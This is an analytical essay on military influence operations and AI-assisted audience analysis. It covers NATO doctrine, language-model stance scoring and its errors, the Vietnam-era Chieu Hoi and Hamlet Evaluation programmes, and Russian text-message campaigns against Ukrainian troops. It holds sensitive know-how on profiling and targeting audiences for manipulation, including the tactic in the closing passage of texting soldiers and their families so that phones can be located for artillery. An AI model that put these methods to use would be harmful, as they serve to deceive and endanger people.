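# Influence campaigns as a military and security tool, and the use of AI to analyse their audiences

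## What information operations are and how audiences are analysed

Information operations are military activities that use information to affect how an adversary or another audience thinks, decides and acts. The audience may be an enemy general, the general's conscripts, a neutral government or the inhabitants of a town. Older methods include leaflets, loudspeakers and fake radio traffic, while newer ones include social media accounts, text messages and AI-made video. Armed forces conduct information operations in war, alongside air strikes and artillery, and in peacetime, alongside exercises and patrols. Intelligence services, companies and political groups do similar work. The broader term "influence campaign" covers any organised effort, open or covert, to change what a chosen audience believes or does.

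CSIAC's *Artificial Intelligence as a Force Multiplier in U.S. Military Information Campaigns*, an undated article from a US defence information centre, traces information operations from Sun Tzu's spies, through the false reports that Saladin planted about the size and position of his army, to the radio stations of the Cold War. Audience analysis has changed much more recently. Staffs used to rely on interviews, surveys and the local press. They can now collect millions of social media posts, and large language models (AI systems trained on text that can read, classify, translate and write) make it easy to go through them all. It is less certain how much planners learn about people from these posts.

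### NATO's definitions

Armed forces use the term "information operations" more narrowly than newspapers do, and they do not all define it the same way. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Information Operations* (AJP-10.1, 2023) calls information operations "a staff function", meaning the work of the people in a headquarters who analyse audiences, plan, coordinate and assess. It calls the leaflets, broadcasts and cyber attacks themselves "information activities", a very broad category that covers anything any unit does, by any means, to affect people's thinking. American usage, like everyday usage, applies "information operations" to the activities themselves. A Federation of American Scientists (FAS) summary of a US Army manual of October 2018 described them as activities that use information to support military objectives or degrade an adversary's functions, including deception and cyberspace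 operations.

Psychological operations are planned messages and other measures that armed forces direct at "approved audiences" to influence their perceptions, attitudes and behaviour for political and military ends. (US forces long called them military information support operations.) "Approved" means that a commander must agree to the choice of audience before specialists design anything for it. According to *AI in Support of StratCom Capabilities* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Bertolin and colleagues, 2024), NATO practice limits the alliance's own psychological operations to true and factual information, attributable to NATO or to a partner that agrees. Many campaigns that journalists call psychological operations would not meet these conditions.

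Military deception has a smaller audience. NATO defines it as deliberate measures to mislead decision-makers into behaving in a way that suits the commander. Behaviour is the focus because a false belief does not help if the enemy general acts the same as before. Deceivers hide their real intentions and display invented ones, and they may want the general to be either confident in a false belief or too unsure to act.

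Public affairs officers, by contrast, owe their audiences accurate and timely information, and they take no part in planning or carrying out deception. Accurate information can also serve a campaign well. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, British Defence Intelligence began publishing daily assessments, based partly on declassified intelligence, to expose Russian failures and forestall Russian claims. Still, the separation from deception is slightly uneasy, because NATO groups public affairs and psychological operations under a single director of communications in each headquarters, and information operations staff coordinate deception plans partly so that the press office does not accidentally contradict them.

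By NATO's definition, propaganda is information that somebody spreads to advance a political cause or opinion, particularly if it is slanted or deceptive. This definition applies to any speaker, so a truthful but one-sided NATO leaflet could fall under it. However, the alliance does not use the word for its own output, and it lists "propaganda facilities" among the capabilities it may try to affect through its information activities.

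### Words and force

NATO sorts the effects of military action into physical effects, virtual effects (on data and networks) and cognitive effects (on perceptions, decisions and behaviour), and calls the cognitive dimension decisive. It reasons that a group acts effectively only if it has the will to act, an understanding of its situation and the capability to respond. Bombing removes capability, jamming disrupts understanding and a broadcast may weaken will, so a commander can choose among them to make a group less effective. A bombing raid can therefore count as an information activity if its purpose is to change what an enemy staff knows or how it makes decisions.

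Information operations staff can nominate targets in the same process that allots aircraft and artillery. They also predict how audiences will react to strikes that other branches propose, and after a strike they try to exploit or mitigate its effects. NATO's standard method for estimating collateral damage does not cover information activities, so the staff must themselves forecast the physical and virtual side effects of a message or network attack before the targeting board can approve it.

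One way to combine messaging with force is to exploit the effects of an attack. In the autumn of 2020, during the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan's drones and rapid advances were already shaking Armenian confidence when Azerbaijan spread images on social media that suggested Armenian morale was crumbling. Few foreign reporters could reach the territory, so hardly anyone could check whether this was true. NATO credits the Azerbaijani campaign with contributing to a decisive victory. That may be right, but the attacks were hurting morale at the same time, and NATO doesn't show how much the images added.

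Armed forces also stage acts for the sake of the message. In Operation Eldest Son, during the Vietnam War, US special forces and CIA operatives doctored ammunition so that it would explode inside the weapon, and slipped it into enemy supply routes. Pamphlets and broadcasts then warned of the dangers of poor Chinese and Soviet munitions. The explosions hurt or killed the people who fired the rounds, but according to CSIAC the main aim was to create distrust, because soldiers fight worse when they suspect their ammunition, as do armies when they suspect their suppliers. Peacetime shows of force work on a milder version of the same principle. Even a limited force makes what diplomats and spokesmen say more credible if it appears in the right place at the right time.

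Militaries can use deception to prepare for an attack. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies ran Operation Fortitude, in which they invented a First United States Army Group in south-east England, with inflatable tanks, to suggest that the invasion would come at the Pas-de-Calais. The audience was the few German commanders who had to decide where to keep their divisions.

### Analysing an audience, step by step

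Target audience analysis is the study of a group to find out whether its behaviour can be changed, by what message and through which channel. British doctrine, which NATO's manual prints alongside the alliance's own, treats it as the last and narrowest of three layers. The first is a general survey of the audiences in a region, and the second is a closer look at those that matter for a given mission. The details vary between countries, but an analysis starts with an objective and then moves to an audience. It next covers the conditions that sustain the audience's behaviour, its susceptibility to a message and the channels that reach it, and ends with an assessment.

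NATO illustrates the method with an imaginary country called Blueland, where an insurgent army recruits many fighters under sixteen. The objective is to change behaviour so that fewer young people are under arms. Software helps little in setting this objective, since someone must decide what the operation is for. Analysts must then turn the objective into something they can measure. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, who wrote for NATO's strategic communications research centre in Riga, warn that analysts tend to keep measuring whatever is easiest to obtain or whatever they measured last time. Software that fills a dashboard with online reactions makes this habit worse.

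To choose an audience, NATO's planners first sort people into three groups: publics, who are only aware of events; stakeholders, who can affect the outcome or be affected by it; and actors, whose actions already affect it. They then chart each group's attitude, from friendly to hostile, against its power to affect the outcome, and mark where they would like the group to move. The sample chart in the manual includes tribes, militias, church leaders and the International Committee of the Red Cross. In Blueland, the planners choose mothers. Sons there gain standing by providing for their mothers, so mothers have influence over them. Many mothers accept the insurgents as one of the few sources of income, but they fear for their children.

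Much of the software for this step collects posts and counts their topics. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues analysed 5.5 million posts from January 2022 on Twitter (now X) and found that the most common hashtags were about bitcoin, football and Covid. In a sample of 6 million from the four weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, three hashtags (for Ukraine, Russia and NATO) made up a quarter of the total. Such counts quickly show which topics are getting attention, but they are poor evidence about a population. People who post differ from people who do not, a few busy accounts can outweigh thousands of quiet ones, and some groups, such as rural mothers in Blueland, may not post at all. Censorship distorts the counts further. Where criticism of a war can lead to prison, the remaining posts overstate support for it, and the software will show a rise in loyalty after a wave of arrests.

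Segmentation, the division of a population into groups that should respond differently to a message, is also largely automatic now. A program compares accounts by age, place, interests and what they share, and groups similar ones together. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, drawing on the marketing literature, report that age, sex and education alone predict behaviour poorly. From the same literature they take several criteria for a useful segment. Its members must be similar enough for one approach to suit them all, and it must be relevant to the campaign's goal and large enough to justify the effort. The campaign must also be able to identify its members and reach them. An algorithm checks few of these criteria. A standard clustering program set to find six groups will return six, whether or not the population is divided that way.

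#### Conditions and vulnerabilities

Once analysts have chosen an audience, they ask what sustains its current behaviour. NATO uses a model from University College London in which any behaviour needs capability (the skill and knowledge to do it), opportunity (surroundings that allow it) and motivation. The model is useful mainly because it shows where messages cannot help. For example, a Blueland mother may already want her son at home. If the insurgents pay the only wage in the district, a leaflet about the dangers of fighting only gives her a motivation she already has. NATO's imaginary plan therefore pairs its messages with support for local employment. In the passage that FAS quotes, the US Army's analysts look for "biases, pressure points, general leanings, and proclivities", which sounds more like a search for weak spots, though the two approaches overlap a good deal in practice.

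Several programs analyse posts for this purpose. One recognises names of people, places and organisations, another assigns a topic, and a sentiment classifier labels the tone positive, negative or neutral. In a sample of 1.5 million posts under the hashtags for Ukraine, Russia and NATO in the first month of the invasion, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that negative posts outnumbered positive ones by about ten to one. But negative posts can express very different attitudes, since a post that mourns a shelled apartment block and a post that curses the Ukrainian government are both negative. Analysts therefore want to know the writer's stance, meaning their attitude to a particular person, country or claim.

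Stance is harder to judge. The same researchers had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, score some 1,500 news articles that mentioned Latvia for their attitude to the Baltic states, NATO, Russia, Ukraine and the West, and averaged the scores for each website. Russian state outlets mostly scored as hostile to Latvia. But among the sites the researchers display, The Insider, an independent outlet best known for investigating Russia's intelligence services, got the most pro-Russian score, with the maximum for Russia and the minimum for Ukraine. The researchers do not discuss this result. Most likely, The Insider had quoted a Kremlin claim to refute it and GPT-4 took the claim as the outlet's own view, a mistake the researchers' instructions had expressly warned against.

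Sarcasm produces the same kind of mistake, since "wonderful, another night in the cellar" is a complaint that opens with a cheerful word. Dialect and slang cause a different kind, because a classifier trained on standard written language will misread a regional variety or mark it neutral when it recognises nothing in it. The speakers of that variety are often the group that a military analyst wants to understand. These errors are all in the same direction, so they do not cancel out over a million posts, and a larger sample makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

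Language models can also score the same text inconsistently. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues gave one Latvian-language article to GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5 a hundred times each, with the same instructions. The scores varied widely from run to run, and GPT-3.5 reported attitudes to NATO and Ukraine where GPT-4 reported none. The researchers concluded that analysts could not fully rely on such models, though they thought them valuable for filtering and summarising. Both models are now several generations old, so the size of the variation is out of date. Repeating the analysis is still a useful check, because a single run doesn't show how stable a score is.

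Programs can identify the stories circulating in a population by first converting each post into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering program then groups similar texts, a filter discards groups with no factual or argumentative content, and a language model summarises each remaining group that is large enough. This saves weeks of reading, but it tends to group a rumour with its rebuttals because they share a topic, and the size threshold excludes stories that only a few people are telling so far.

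#### Susceptibility

A group may have a vulnerability and still not respond to any message a foreign army can send. NATO's analysts rate each possible psychological effect from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including how vital it is to the objective, how easily they can reach the audience and how hard it would be for the audience to recover. US special forces devised this scheme, known as CARVER, during the Vietnam War to rank targets. Both the individual scores and their total reflect the analysts' judgement rather than measurement.

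Psychographic profiling is meant to be more exact. A program infers a person's values, fears and personality from posts and other data, usually in terms of five broad personality traits, and the campaign fits its message to the profile. CSIAC lists this among the things AI can do for US forces, and GoLaxy, a Chinese company, has built a system for profiling audiences. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues are more sceptical, citing the fundamental attribution error, which is the habit of explaining conduct by character and overlooking the situation. A conscript may desert because the road home is open, or stay because the secret police are watching his family, and a personality score reflects neither circumstance. They do acknowledge research in which advertising that used psychological profiles worked better than advertising that did not. The profiles may therefore carry some information, but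 it is doubtful that they can predict what a particular person will do.

The newest technique uses a language model to simulate the audience. An analyst describes a group to the model and asks how its members would react to an event or a message. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tried this with an imaginary military exercise in Latvia and two invented groups, young Russian-speaking sports fans in large EU cities and middle-aged Latvian-speaking men near the eastern border. For both groups, the model predicted that a display of force would deepen mistrust. The researchers called the answers generic and attributed this partly to how little they had told the model. A more basic problem is that the model has only the analyst's description and its training text to work from, and no data from the people concerned. If the description is a stereotype, the model will fluently elaborate on it. Researchers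 have begun testing whether simulated audiences can still predict how real ones react.

#### Channels

People take most of what they believe from sources they already trust, and NATO tells its analysts to map these sources by identifying which radio stations and messaging services a group uses, where its members meet, and whose opinions they value. Analysts can learn some of this by surveying people about where they heard a piece of news, which can reveal channels that software will not detect, such as a village market.

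To study online audiences, analysts draw networks in which each account is a point and each repost is a line from the account that shares a post to the account that wrote it. An account that many others repost has a high "in-degree". PageRank, the measure on which Google built its search engine, gives more weight to reposts from accounts that are themselves often reposted. Other methods are used to find communities. The Louvain method divides the network into groups with many more lines inside them than would be expected by chance, and k-core decomposition removes loosely connected accounts in stages until only a dense core remains. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues applied both methods to reposts about the war in Ukraine and found distinct communities with influential accounts in each.

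The maps are good at showing who passes material to whom, but not who influences whom. People repost things to mock them, automated accounts inflate each other's standing, and a central account may just be quick to repeat what everyone was about to hear anyway. Private chats, where much persuasion between friends and relatives happens, do not appear on the maps.

### What a classifier's errors do to a plan

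Most of these techniques produce a list of accounts that a program has selected as worth messaging.

Take 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5%, or 50,000, belong to people whom the right message would persuade. A classifier finds 80% of them, which is 40,000. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 950,000, which is 95,000. The planner receives a list of 135,000 accounts, and 40,000 divided by 135,000 is about 30%. Seven in ten people on the list do not belong there. In general, if *b* is the persuadable share of the population, *h* the share of them that the classifier finds and *f* the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, the persuadable share of the list is

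*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Unpersuadable people are so numerous that a 10% error rate among them produces more wrong flags than an 80% success rate among the persuadable produces correct ones. Overall accuracy conceals this problem. The classifier labels 89.5% of accounts correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would label 95% correctly.

The list's usefulness depends on what the planner does with it. It helps if the message is cheap and harmless. Writing to everyone would take 20 messages for each persuadable person reached, while writing only to the list takes between three and four but misses 10,000 persuadable people. Wrongly including someone matters more if the message can harm them. An invitation to desert may put a soldier in danger if an officer finds it on the soldier's phone, and 95,000 of the recipients would never have considered deserting. The list is even worse as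 evidence about individuals. A planner who treated its members as sympathisers, whether to protect, recruit or arrest them, would be wrong 70% of the time.

When persuadable people are rare, reducing false alarms improves the list more than finding more of them does. By the same formula, if the classifier found every persuadable person but still flagged 10% of the rest, the persuadable share of the list would rise only to 34%. If it still found 80% but wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest, the share would rise to 81%. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of people are persuadable. If the true figure were 1%, only about 7% of the people on the original classifier's list would be persuadable.

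In practice, the planner does not know these percentages. Measuring them requires a set of people known to be persuadable, meaning people who received a message and changed their behaviour because of it. Analysts seldom have such a set, so they train and test their models on substitutes, such as accounts that post in a moderate tone or have followed pages on both sides. A model can score very well at identifying these accounts and still be poor at identifying persuadable people.

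### Reach and effect

NATO distinguishes four kinds of assessment. Measures of activity record what the unit did, such as how many leaflets it printed and how many it dropped, where and when. Measures of performance compare this with the plan, so delivering 500 leaflets out of 500 intended is a perfect result. Measures of effectiveness assess whether the audience or the situation changed as intended. The measure of success is the commander's judgement, supported by objective data, of whether the mission is achieving its aim. NATO admits that effects come late and that its staff often cannot get access to the people concerned.

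In Blueland, the proposed evidence is more jobs and more men of fighting age working in them. This is a proper measure of effectiveness because it concerns what people do. But it would not prove that the leaflets worked, since a good harvest could fill the same jobs. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from SKEMA Publika, the think tank of a French business school, argues that influence can be assessed rigorously only as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the campaign. Narratives, networks and platform statistics can help produce that estimate but cannot replace it.

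That standard is strict, and wartime staffs will rarely meet it in full. But the classifier example suggests that they still need some comparison. If the message wins over 2% of the persuadable people it reaches, that is 800 people on a list of 135,000, or 0.6%. An analyst could not distinguish so small a change from the ordinary fluctuations of a war without comparing the list to a similar group that did not receive the message.

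Analysis by software tends to favour measures that are easy to collect. In Cyber Fortress, an exercise in Virginia on a simulated internet, the attacking teams used AI to watch how people reacted to their messages, amplify those that gained traction and rework those that did not. CSIAC presents this as a great advantage but gives no figures. This process makes a campaign better at producing reactions, but those include anger and ridicule, and a campaign can provoke plenty of both without getting anyone to change sides.

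Outside researchers have even less evidence about a campaign, as they can usually see only where its material spread. In 2020 the investigator Ben Nimmo published *The Breakout Scale*, a six-step scale he devised for these researchers.

| Category | How far the campaign has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
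| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat the material uncritically |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

The Breakout Scale lets investigators compare campaigns quickly using public evidence. It also tempers alarm, because an operation with thousands of fake accounts that talk only to each other stays in Category 1. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that the scale rates impact without requiring anyone to measure changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. This makes the scale easier to use, but a high rating does not show that the audience was persuaded, since a newspaper may carry a false story to a million readers who do not believe it. A call for violence qualifies for the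 top category whether or not anybody acts on it, so a high rating can reflect danger as well as reach.

EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compares several schemes for measuring impact, including the Breakout Scale and EU DisinfoLab's own index, and finds that they use different names for impact and emphasise different aspects of it. Two reports that both call a campaign "effective" may therefore be based on very different measures.

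AI adds to the problems with scales that rate campaigns by how far they spread. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the Breakout Scale suits campaigns that try to go viral but is inadequate for those that do not. A campaign that sends a different message to each of several hundred officials does not need a wider audience, so it would rank at the bottom of the scale even if it succeeded completely. Operation Fortitude would have scored no better, because it depended on a handful of German officers and on nobody else noticing.

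## The United States in Vietnam: defection appeals and early computer analysis of opinion

From 1963 the South Vietnamese government, with American money and advice, ran a campaign called Chieu Hoi, or "Open Arms", to persuade members of the Viet Cong, the communist-led insurgents in the South, to defect. By the end of 1971 officials had recorded about 194,000 defectors. During the same war, American officials and contractors tried to track the state of the countryside by computer. Both efforts produced exact monthly figures, but many people who worked with the figures doubted what they meant, even for defections, which can be counted directly.

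### How Open Arms worked

Koch (1973) gives a detailed account of the programme in *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971*, which she wrote at RAND, a research organisation, for the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). She had helped to develop the programme in the field. British and American advisers took the idea from campaigns in Malaya and the Philippines and persuaded President Ngo Dinh Diem to adopt it. He announced the programme on 17 April 1963. Its main audience was southern guerrillas rather than North Vietnamese soldiers, according to Chandler's *Chieu Hoi Surrender Programs*.

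Aircraft dropped leaflets and broadcast appeals through loudspeakers. The leaflet defectors mentioned most often was a safe-conduct pass printed in several languages, but allied troops had orders to accept anyone who surrendered voluntarily, with or without a pass. Defectors then went to a reception centre, where interrogators questioned them about their units and weapons, and instructors gave them political lectures and sometimes taught them a trade. They left after 45 to 60 days with a six-month deferment from the draft. Some joined Armed Propaganda Teams, which visited contested villages and talked to the families of men still fighting. Their presence was evidence that the government did not kill defectors.

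In appeals to defect, keeping the promises made to defectors mattered as much as the leaflets. In late November 1964, a campaign run from outside one province in the Mekong Delta induced some 4,000 Viet Cong to surrender in that province. Nobody had told the provincial officials, who had no food, housing or medical care ready, and most of the defectors left within a week.

Aircraft dropped 132 million leaflets on 19 and 20 January 1966 to open the campaign for Tet, the Vietnamese New Year, when families traditionally reunite. They dropped 713 million in March 1969, which Koch calls a typical month. She also cites an estimate of nearly four billion for the amnesty campaign up to the spring of 1971. At the March 1969 rate, aircraft would have dropped that many in less than six months, so either the two figures cover different leaflets or one of them is wrong.

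Planners combined these appeals with military pressure. Psywarrior's *The Nguyen Trai PSYOP Campaign* describes a drive in the summer of 1969 that aimed for 9,000 defectors in three months, using loudspeakers, leaflets, contact with families, publicised prisoner releases and civic projects, timed to exploit the enemy's position. When troops took an area and stayed, many guerrillas defected, partly because the Viet Cong could no longer easily punish their families. Search-and-destroy sweeps, however, discouraged defection. Paul Neilson, an American official on the programme, wrote in February 1968 that troops in heavy combat were often reluctant to recognise even prisoners of war, let alone defectors.

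### Counting defectors

Koch puts the cost per defector at $14 in the first years and $350 in 1969, and gives two figures for 1967, $250 and over $350. Dividing the programme's total budget by the number of defectors gives a more erratic series.

| Year | Recorded defectors | Total budget or cost | Cost per defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 11,248 | | |
| 1964 | 5,417 | | |
| 1965 | 11,123 | | |
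| 1966 | 20,242 | | |
| 1967 | 27,178 | $9.9 million | $360 |
| 1968 | 18,171 | $22.9 million | $1,260 |
| 1969 | 47,023 | $28.5 million | $610 |
| 1970 | 32,565 | $12.9 million | $400 |
| 1971 | 20,244 | | |

The cost per defector rose sharply in 1968, mainly because the programme's total cost more than doubled. The number of defectors also fell by a third that year, the year of the Viet Cong's Tet Offensive. Even the higher figures leave out the cost of military operations and much of the cost of persuasion, since a separate American office, the Joint US Public Affairs Office, paid for printing the leaflets until 1971.

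Officials nevertheless considered defectors well worth the effort. According to one calculation that Koch reports, more than 3,000 allied troops would have died eliminating the 17,671 military defectors of 1967 in battle. This assumes that all of the defectors would otherwise have kept fighting, but some would surely have deserted and gone home, as other guerrillas did without entering a reception centre.

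The number of defectors was also disputed. By late 1964 American advisers thought that only 8,000 to 10,000 of the first 16,000 were genuine. Officials counted some men twice because they went home, were picked up by Viet Cong recruiters and defected again. Others were Viet Cong agents, but Koch found no total for them. The "other" category, 11% of defectors from 1967 to 1971, included porters and draft dodgers who had supported the Viet Cong. In November 1971 the monthly total jumped to 3,090, but 2,297 were prisoners of war whom the government had reclassified as defectors.

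Reward payments made the defection records less reliable. A scheme that began in two provinces in 1967, and went nationwide in November 1968, paid anyone who persuaded a fighter to defect. The reward ranged from 3,000 piastres for a guerrilla to 250,000 for the commander of a military region. Staff at the reception centres began offering to split the reward with new arrivals who named a false persuader. Officials attributed three-quarters of defections in the first half of 1969 to the scheme, then abolished it that summer. Much of this fraud involved real defectors and invented persuaders, so it distorted the evidence about why people defected more than it distorted the total. But officials also reclassified some of the record 1969 intake as refugees or forced labourers who had never been Viet Cong.

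Targets added to the pressure. The goal for 1967 was 45,000 defectors, far more than actually came. In March 1969 Raymond Jones, who headed the American side of the programme, told his staff that higher authorities must not assign goals to provinces, because experience had shown this to be "entirely counterproductive".

### What the defectors told interviewers

Goure (1968), in *Inducements and Deterrents to Defection*, analysed RAND's interviews with 125 defectors. As reasons for leaving, they mentioned personal hardship most often, then fear of being killed, then their families' poverty. Dissatisfaction with the Viet Cong's policies came seventh and loss of faith in victory eighth. Leaflets and broadcasts are not on the list, which is unsurprising, since they are not in themselves reasons to leave.

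The interviews suggest that leaflets could help by reducing would-be defectors' fear of what the government would do to them. Most defectors had planned their escape carefully, but this fear delayed them, as did the Viet Cong's surveillance of its own men, which leaflets could do little about. Carrier and Thomson (1966), in *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale*, drew on interviews and on the personnel cards of over a thousand defectors. According to Koch's summary, they found that several factors usually worked together to prompt defection, including hunger, illness, air attacks, weariness and knowing that the programme offered a way home.

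Knowing about the offer was not enough to make guerrillas defect, however. Koch writes that most prisoners of war had also heard of it, but had expected harsh treatment or had not found a chance to leave before they were captured. Prisoners are a useful comparison because RAND's lists of motives come only from people who defected. Nearly every guerrilla was tired and badly fed, so hardship may explain why defectors were unhappy but not why they left when their comrades stayed. Defectors living in a government centre also had good reason to praise the government's pass.

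In another set of interviews, by the researcher Paul Berman, defectors whom the Viet Cong had coerced into joining had served a median of 7.5 months, against 36 months for volunteers. The volunteers had had longer to serve, because the Viet Cong relied mainly on volunteers until about 1962 and used much more coercion afterwards. The difference is therefore easy to misread as evidence that coerced recruits left sooner.

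### Separating the message from the force

Koch concedes that it is hard to prove a close link between the leaflets and the number of defectors, but says there is "little doubt" that the leaflets had an impact. Her best evidence comes from the Viet Cong, whose cadres gathered up and burned leaflets and tried to drown out the loudspeakers. In an April 1971 assessment captured by allied forces, a Viet Cong regional headquarters complained that many of its troops read the leaflets and listened to enemy radio, and that half the local guerrillas in some districts had defected. These officers had no motive to flatter the Americans, but they also blamed other things, including the secure life in government areas and the enemy's intelligence work.

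After one battle in Operation Paul Revere, 90% of the Viet Cong whom troops could search had leaflets on them. This shows that the leaflets reached them, but it is weak evidence that leaflets led to defections, because the people searched had been killed, wounded or captured and had not defected.

In the 1966 Tet campaign, 132 million leaflets were dropped. Over the next three weeks, 2,336 people defected, double that year's three-week average of about 1,170. But Koch reports that defections rose to two or three times the normal rate every Tet. Homesickness at New Year could account for much of that rise, and because there was a leaflet campaign every year, there was no Tet without one for comparison.

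Political and military events affected the number of defections at least as much. Defections fell from 1,700 in May 1963 to under 100 in November, when a coup overthrew Diem. They also fell from 10,603 in the first quarter of 1967 to 2,541 in the first quarter of 1968, during and just after the Tet Offensive.

There may not be a single correct share of the credit to give the leaflets. Suppose that a guerrilla defects only if military pressure makes him desperate and a believable promise convinces him that the government will spare him. If either is missing, he stays, so each appears responsible for the whole effect and the two shares add up to 200%. A planner can more usefully ask how many more people defect when leaflets are added to a given level of pressure. The same question applies to the defection messages that Iranian soldiers received in 2026.

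### Simulmatics

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his colleagues at the Simulmatics Corporation had already tried to estimate public opinion by computer in the United States. Before the 1960 presidential election, they sorted the respondents from more than 100,000 old poll interviews into 480 types by characteristics such as region, religion, race and party. For each type they recorded attitudes on 52 issues. To estimate the effect of John F. Kennedy's Catholicism, they made assumptions about how each type would react and added up the types in proportion to their numbers in each state. The model's ranking of states by likely support for Kennedy matched the result fairly well outside the South.

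The model's influence is much less certain. Even a good forecast would not show that the firm's advice had won any votes. The firm advised Kennedy to confront anti-Catholic prejudice openly, but he had already done so in the West Virginia primary that spring, and his aides denied relying on the model.

South Vietnam had no comparable stock of polls, and Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population* points out that it lacked even a reliable census. Simulmatics therefore did fairly conventional social research when it worked there for ARPA. Its 1966 study of Chieu Hoi, which the archive at Texas Tech University lists as *Improving the Effectiveness of the Chieu Hoi Program*, examined family, village and religious life and produced recommendations rather than a simulation. The researchers argued that Viet Cong leaders would defect only if they had both personal grievances and a political justification,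 and sensibly recommended that the government offer them careers equal to those they would give up. South Vietnam announced such a policy in April 1967, under American pressure, but its ministries largely ignored it.

Other findings were shakier. Simulmatics held that Vietnamese people tended to adopt socially convenient identities and play down facts about their lives that did not fit. This is a sweeping claim about a whole nation, and if it were true, it would also be a reason to distrust what Vietnamese people told interviewers, including Simulmatics' own.

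### The Hamlet Evaluation System

In October 1966 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, asked the CIA to design a computer system to measure progress in the countryside. The Hamlet Evaluation System was working by the spring of 1967 and ran until 1973. Every month, the American adviser in each district rated each hamlet, the smallest unit of rural settlement. Ctrl + All's *Hamlet Evaluation System (HAMLA) Files, 1967* shows that a monthly record held the hamlet's population, its location and the answers to questions about its security, politics and economy. Computers in Saigon turned the ratings of more than 11,000 hamlets into statistics and maps showing which side controlled which areas. In 1969, 90.5% of the rural population lived in hamlets graded A to C, the relatively secure grades.

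This procedure recorded an American officer's judgement of a place and did not poll the villagers. According to Belcher, the officer often had little information, since most advisers spoke poor Vietnamese and depended on local officials and interpreters. Advisers also had reason to worry that a bad rating for the district would reflect badly on them. Feichtinger (2022), in *Computing Counterinsurgency*, calls the system highly controversial even at the time, and according to Belcher it became a point of conflict between the war's managers, an increasingly sceptical press and the anti-war movement. Problems with the data led to major revisions in 1969 and 1971.

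The US Army hired Simulmatics to test the system. Pool, Fowler and colleagues visited forty districts from August 1967 and compared the advisers' ratings with those of villagers, hamlet chiefs and the team's own analysts (*Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, 1968). They found the ratings reasonably reliable for trends in security, less clearly so for economic and social development, and questionable for specific facts about a single hamlet. They found no sign that advisers were inflating their scores. Ratings were more reliable when the adviser knew some Vietnamese or had a civilian colleague.

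This verdict was more favourable than the critics expected, but it was narrow. Pool and colleagues were testing reliability, meaning whether different observers agree. They stated that validity, meaning whether the ratings match the truth, was "impossible to prove" without an independent standard. Observers could agree and still be wrong if, for example, they all relied on the same hamlet chief. The researchers also noticed that advisers changed their ratings most at the beginning and in the middle of their tours. They proposed that advisers mark a rating with an asterisk when their own view had changed but the hamlet had not, so that the new rating would not be mistaken for a gain or loss in the war.

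The data still had some value in aggregate. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, a later statistical study, used them to show that killings of civilians varied with how firmly each side controlled the territory, as theories of civil war predict. Advisers could partly observe territorial control from attacks, outposts and whether officials dared to sleep in the village. They could not observe private loyalty, and a secure hamlet could be full of people who complied only out of caution.

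### A comparison nobody made

The two programmes nearly allowed a real test of whether the leaflets worked. The Hamlet Evaluation System recorded the military situation in each hamlet every month. George Allen, the CIA officer who helped to design it, recalled that other computer files in Saigon held the coordinates of air strikes and the former locations of defectors. Analysts could have compared the number of defectors from areas that received leaflets with the number from areas under similar military pressure that did not.

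To find out what the leaflets added, planners would have needed to know where and when they fell. In January 1968 Barry Zorthian, who ran the Joint US Public Affairs Office, complained that field records of leaflet drops, loudspeaker flights and contacts with Viet Cong families were practically nonexistent. Planners would also have had to list suitable areas and choose by lot which ones received leaflets first, because they normally sent leaflets where they already expected defections. Wind, radio and word of mouth would have made the results less clear, and commanders might have objected to the delay. But the campaign was dropping hundreds of millions of leaflets a month without finding out what they added, so a delay of a few weeks in some districts would have done it little harm.

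## Russia against Ukraine and its supporters since 2014

In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea and began backing armed separatists in eastern Ukraine, and in February 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion. Its influence campaigns during the war have mainly targeted Ukrainian troops and voters in the countries that arm Ukraine. Text messages can be aimed more precisely than the leaflets dropped in Vietnam, because each message goes to a particular phone, and that phone can reveal where its owner is.

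### Text messages at the front

On 31 January 2017 the Ukrainian television journalist Julia Kirienko was sheltering with soldiers and medics two miles from the front at Avdiivka when everyone's phone received the same text, telling the soldiers that "they'll find your bodies when the snow melts". Associated Press documented nearly four dozen such messages, the first from 2014. Some were plain threats. Many were made to look as if they came from fellow soldiers, including texts sent to troops at Debaltseve in 2015 claiming that their commander had deserted.

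The senders of the texts almost certainly used cell site simulators, devices that imitate a phone tower so that nearby phones connect to them. A Ukrainian phone company reached this conclusion in 2014, according to a specialist who worked on its investigation, and the head of Ukraine's cyberpolice agreed. The most likely device is the Leer-3, a Russian truck-mounted system that carries its simulator on a drone. A Russian military magazine reported that it covers an area 6 kilometres wide and can handle 2,000 phone connections at once. Russia's defence ministry did not comment. A Ukrainian security official later told Kyiv Post that Russian forces often sent mass texts this way.

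Task & Purpose quotes Liam Collins, a US Army colonel who had spent a lot of time in Ukraine, on a deadlier use of the texts. Soldiers first receive a message that they are "surrounded and abandoned". Minutes later their families receive one that reads "Your son is killed in action", and many call or text the soldier at once. A third message tells the soldiers to "retreat and live". Artillery then fires where the Russians have detected a large group of phones.

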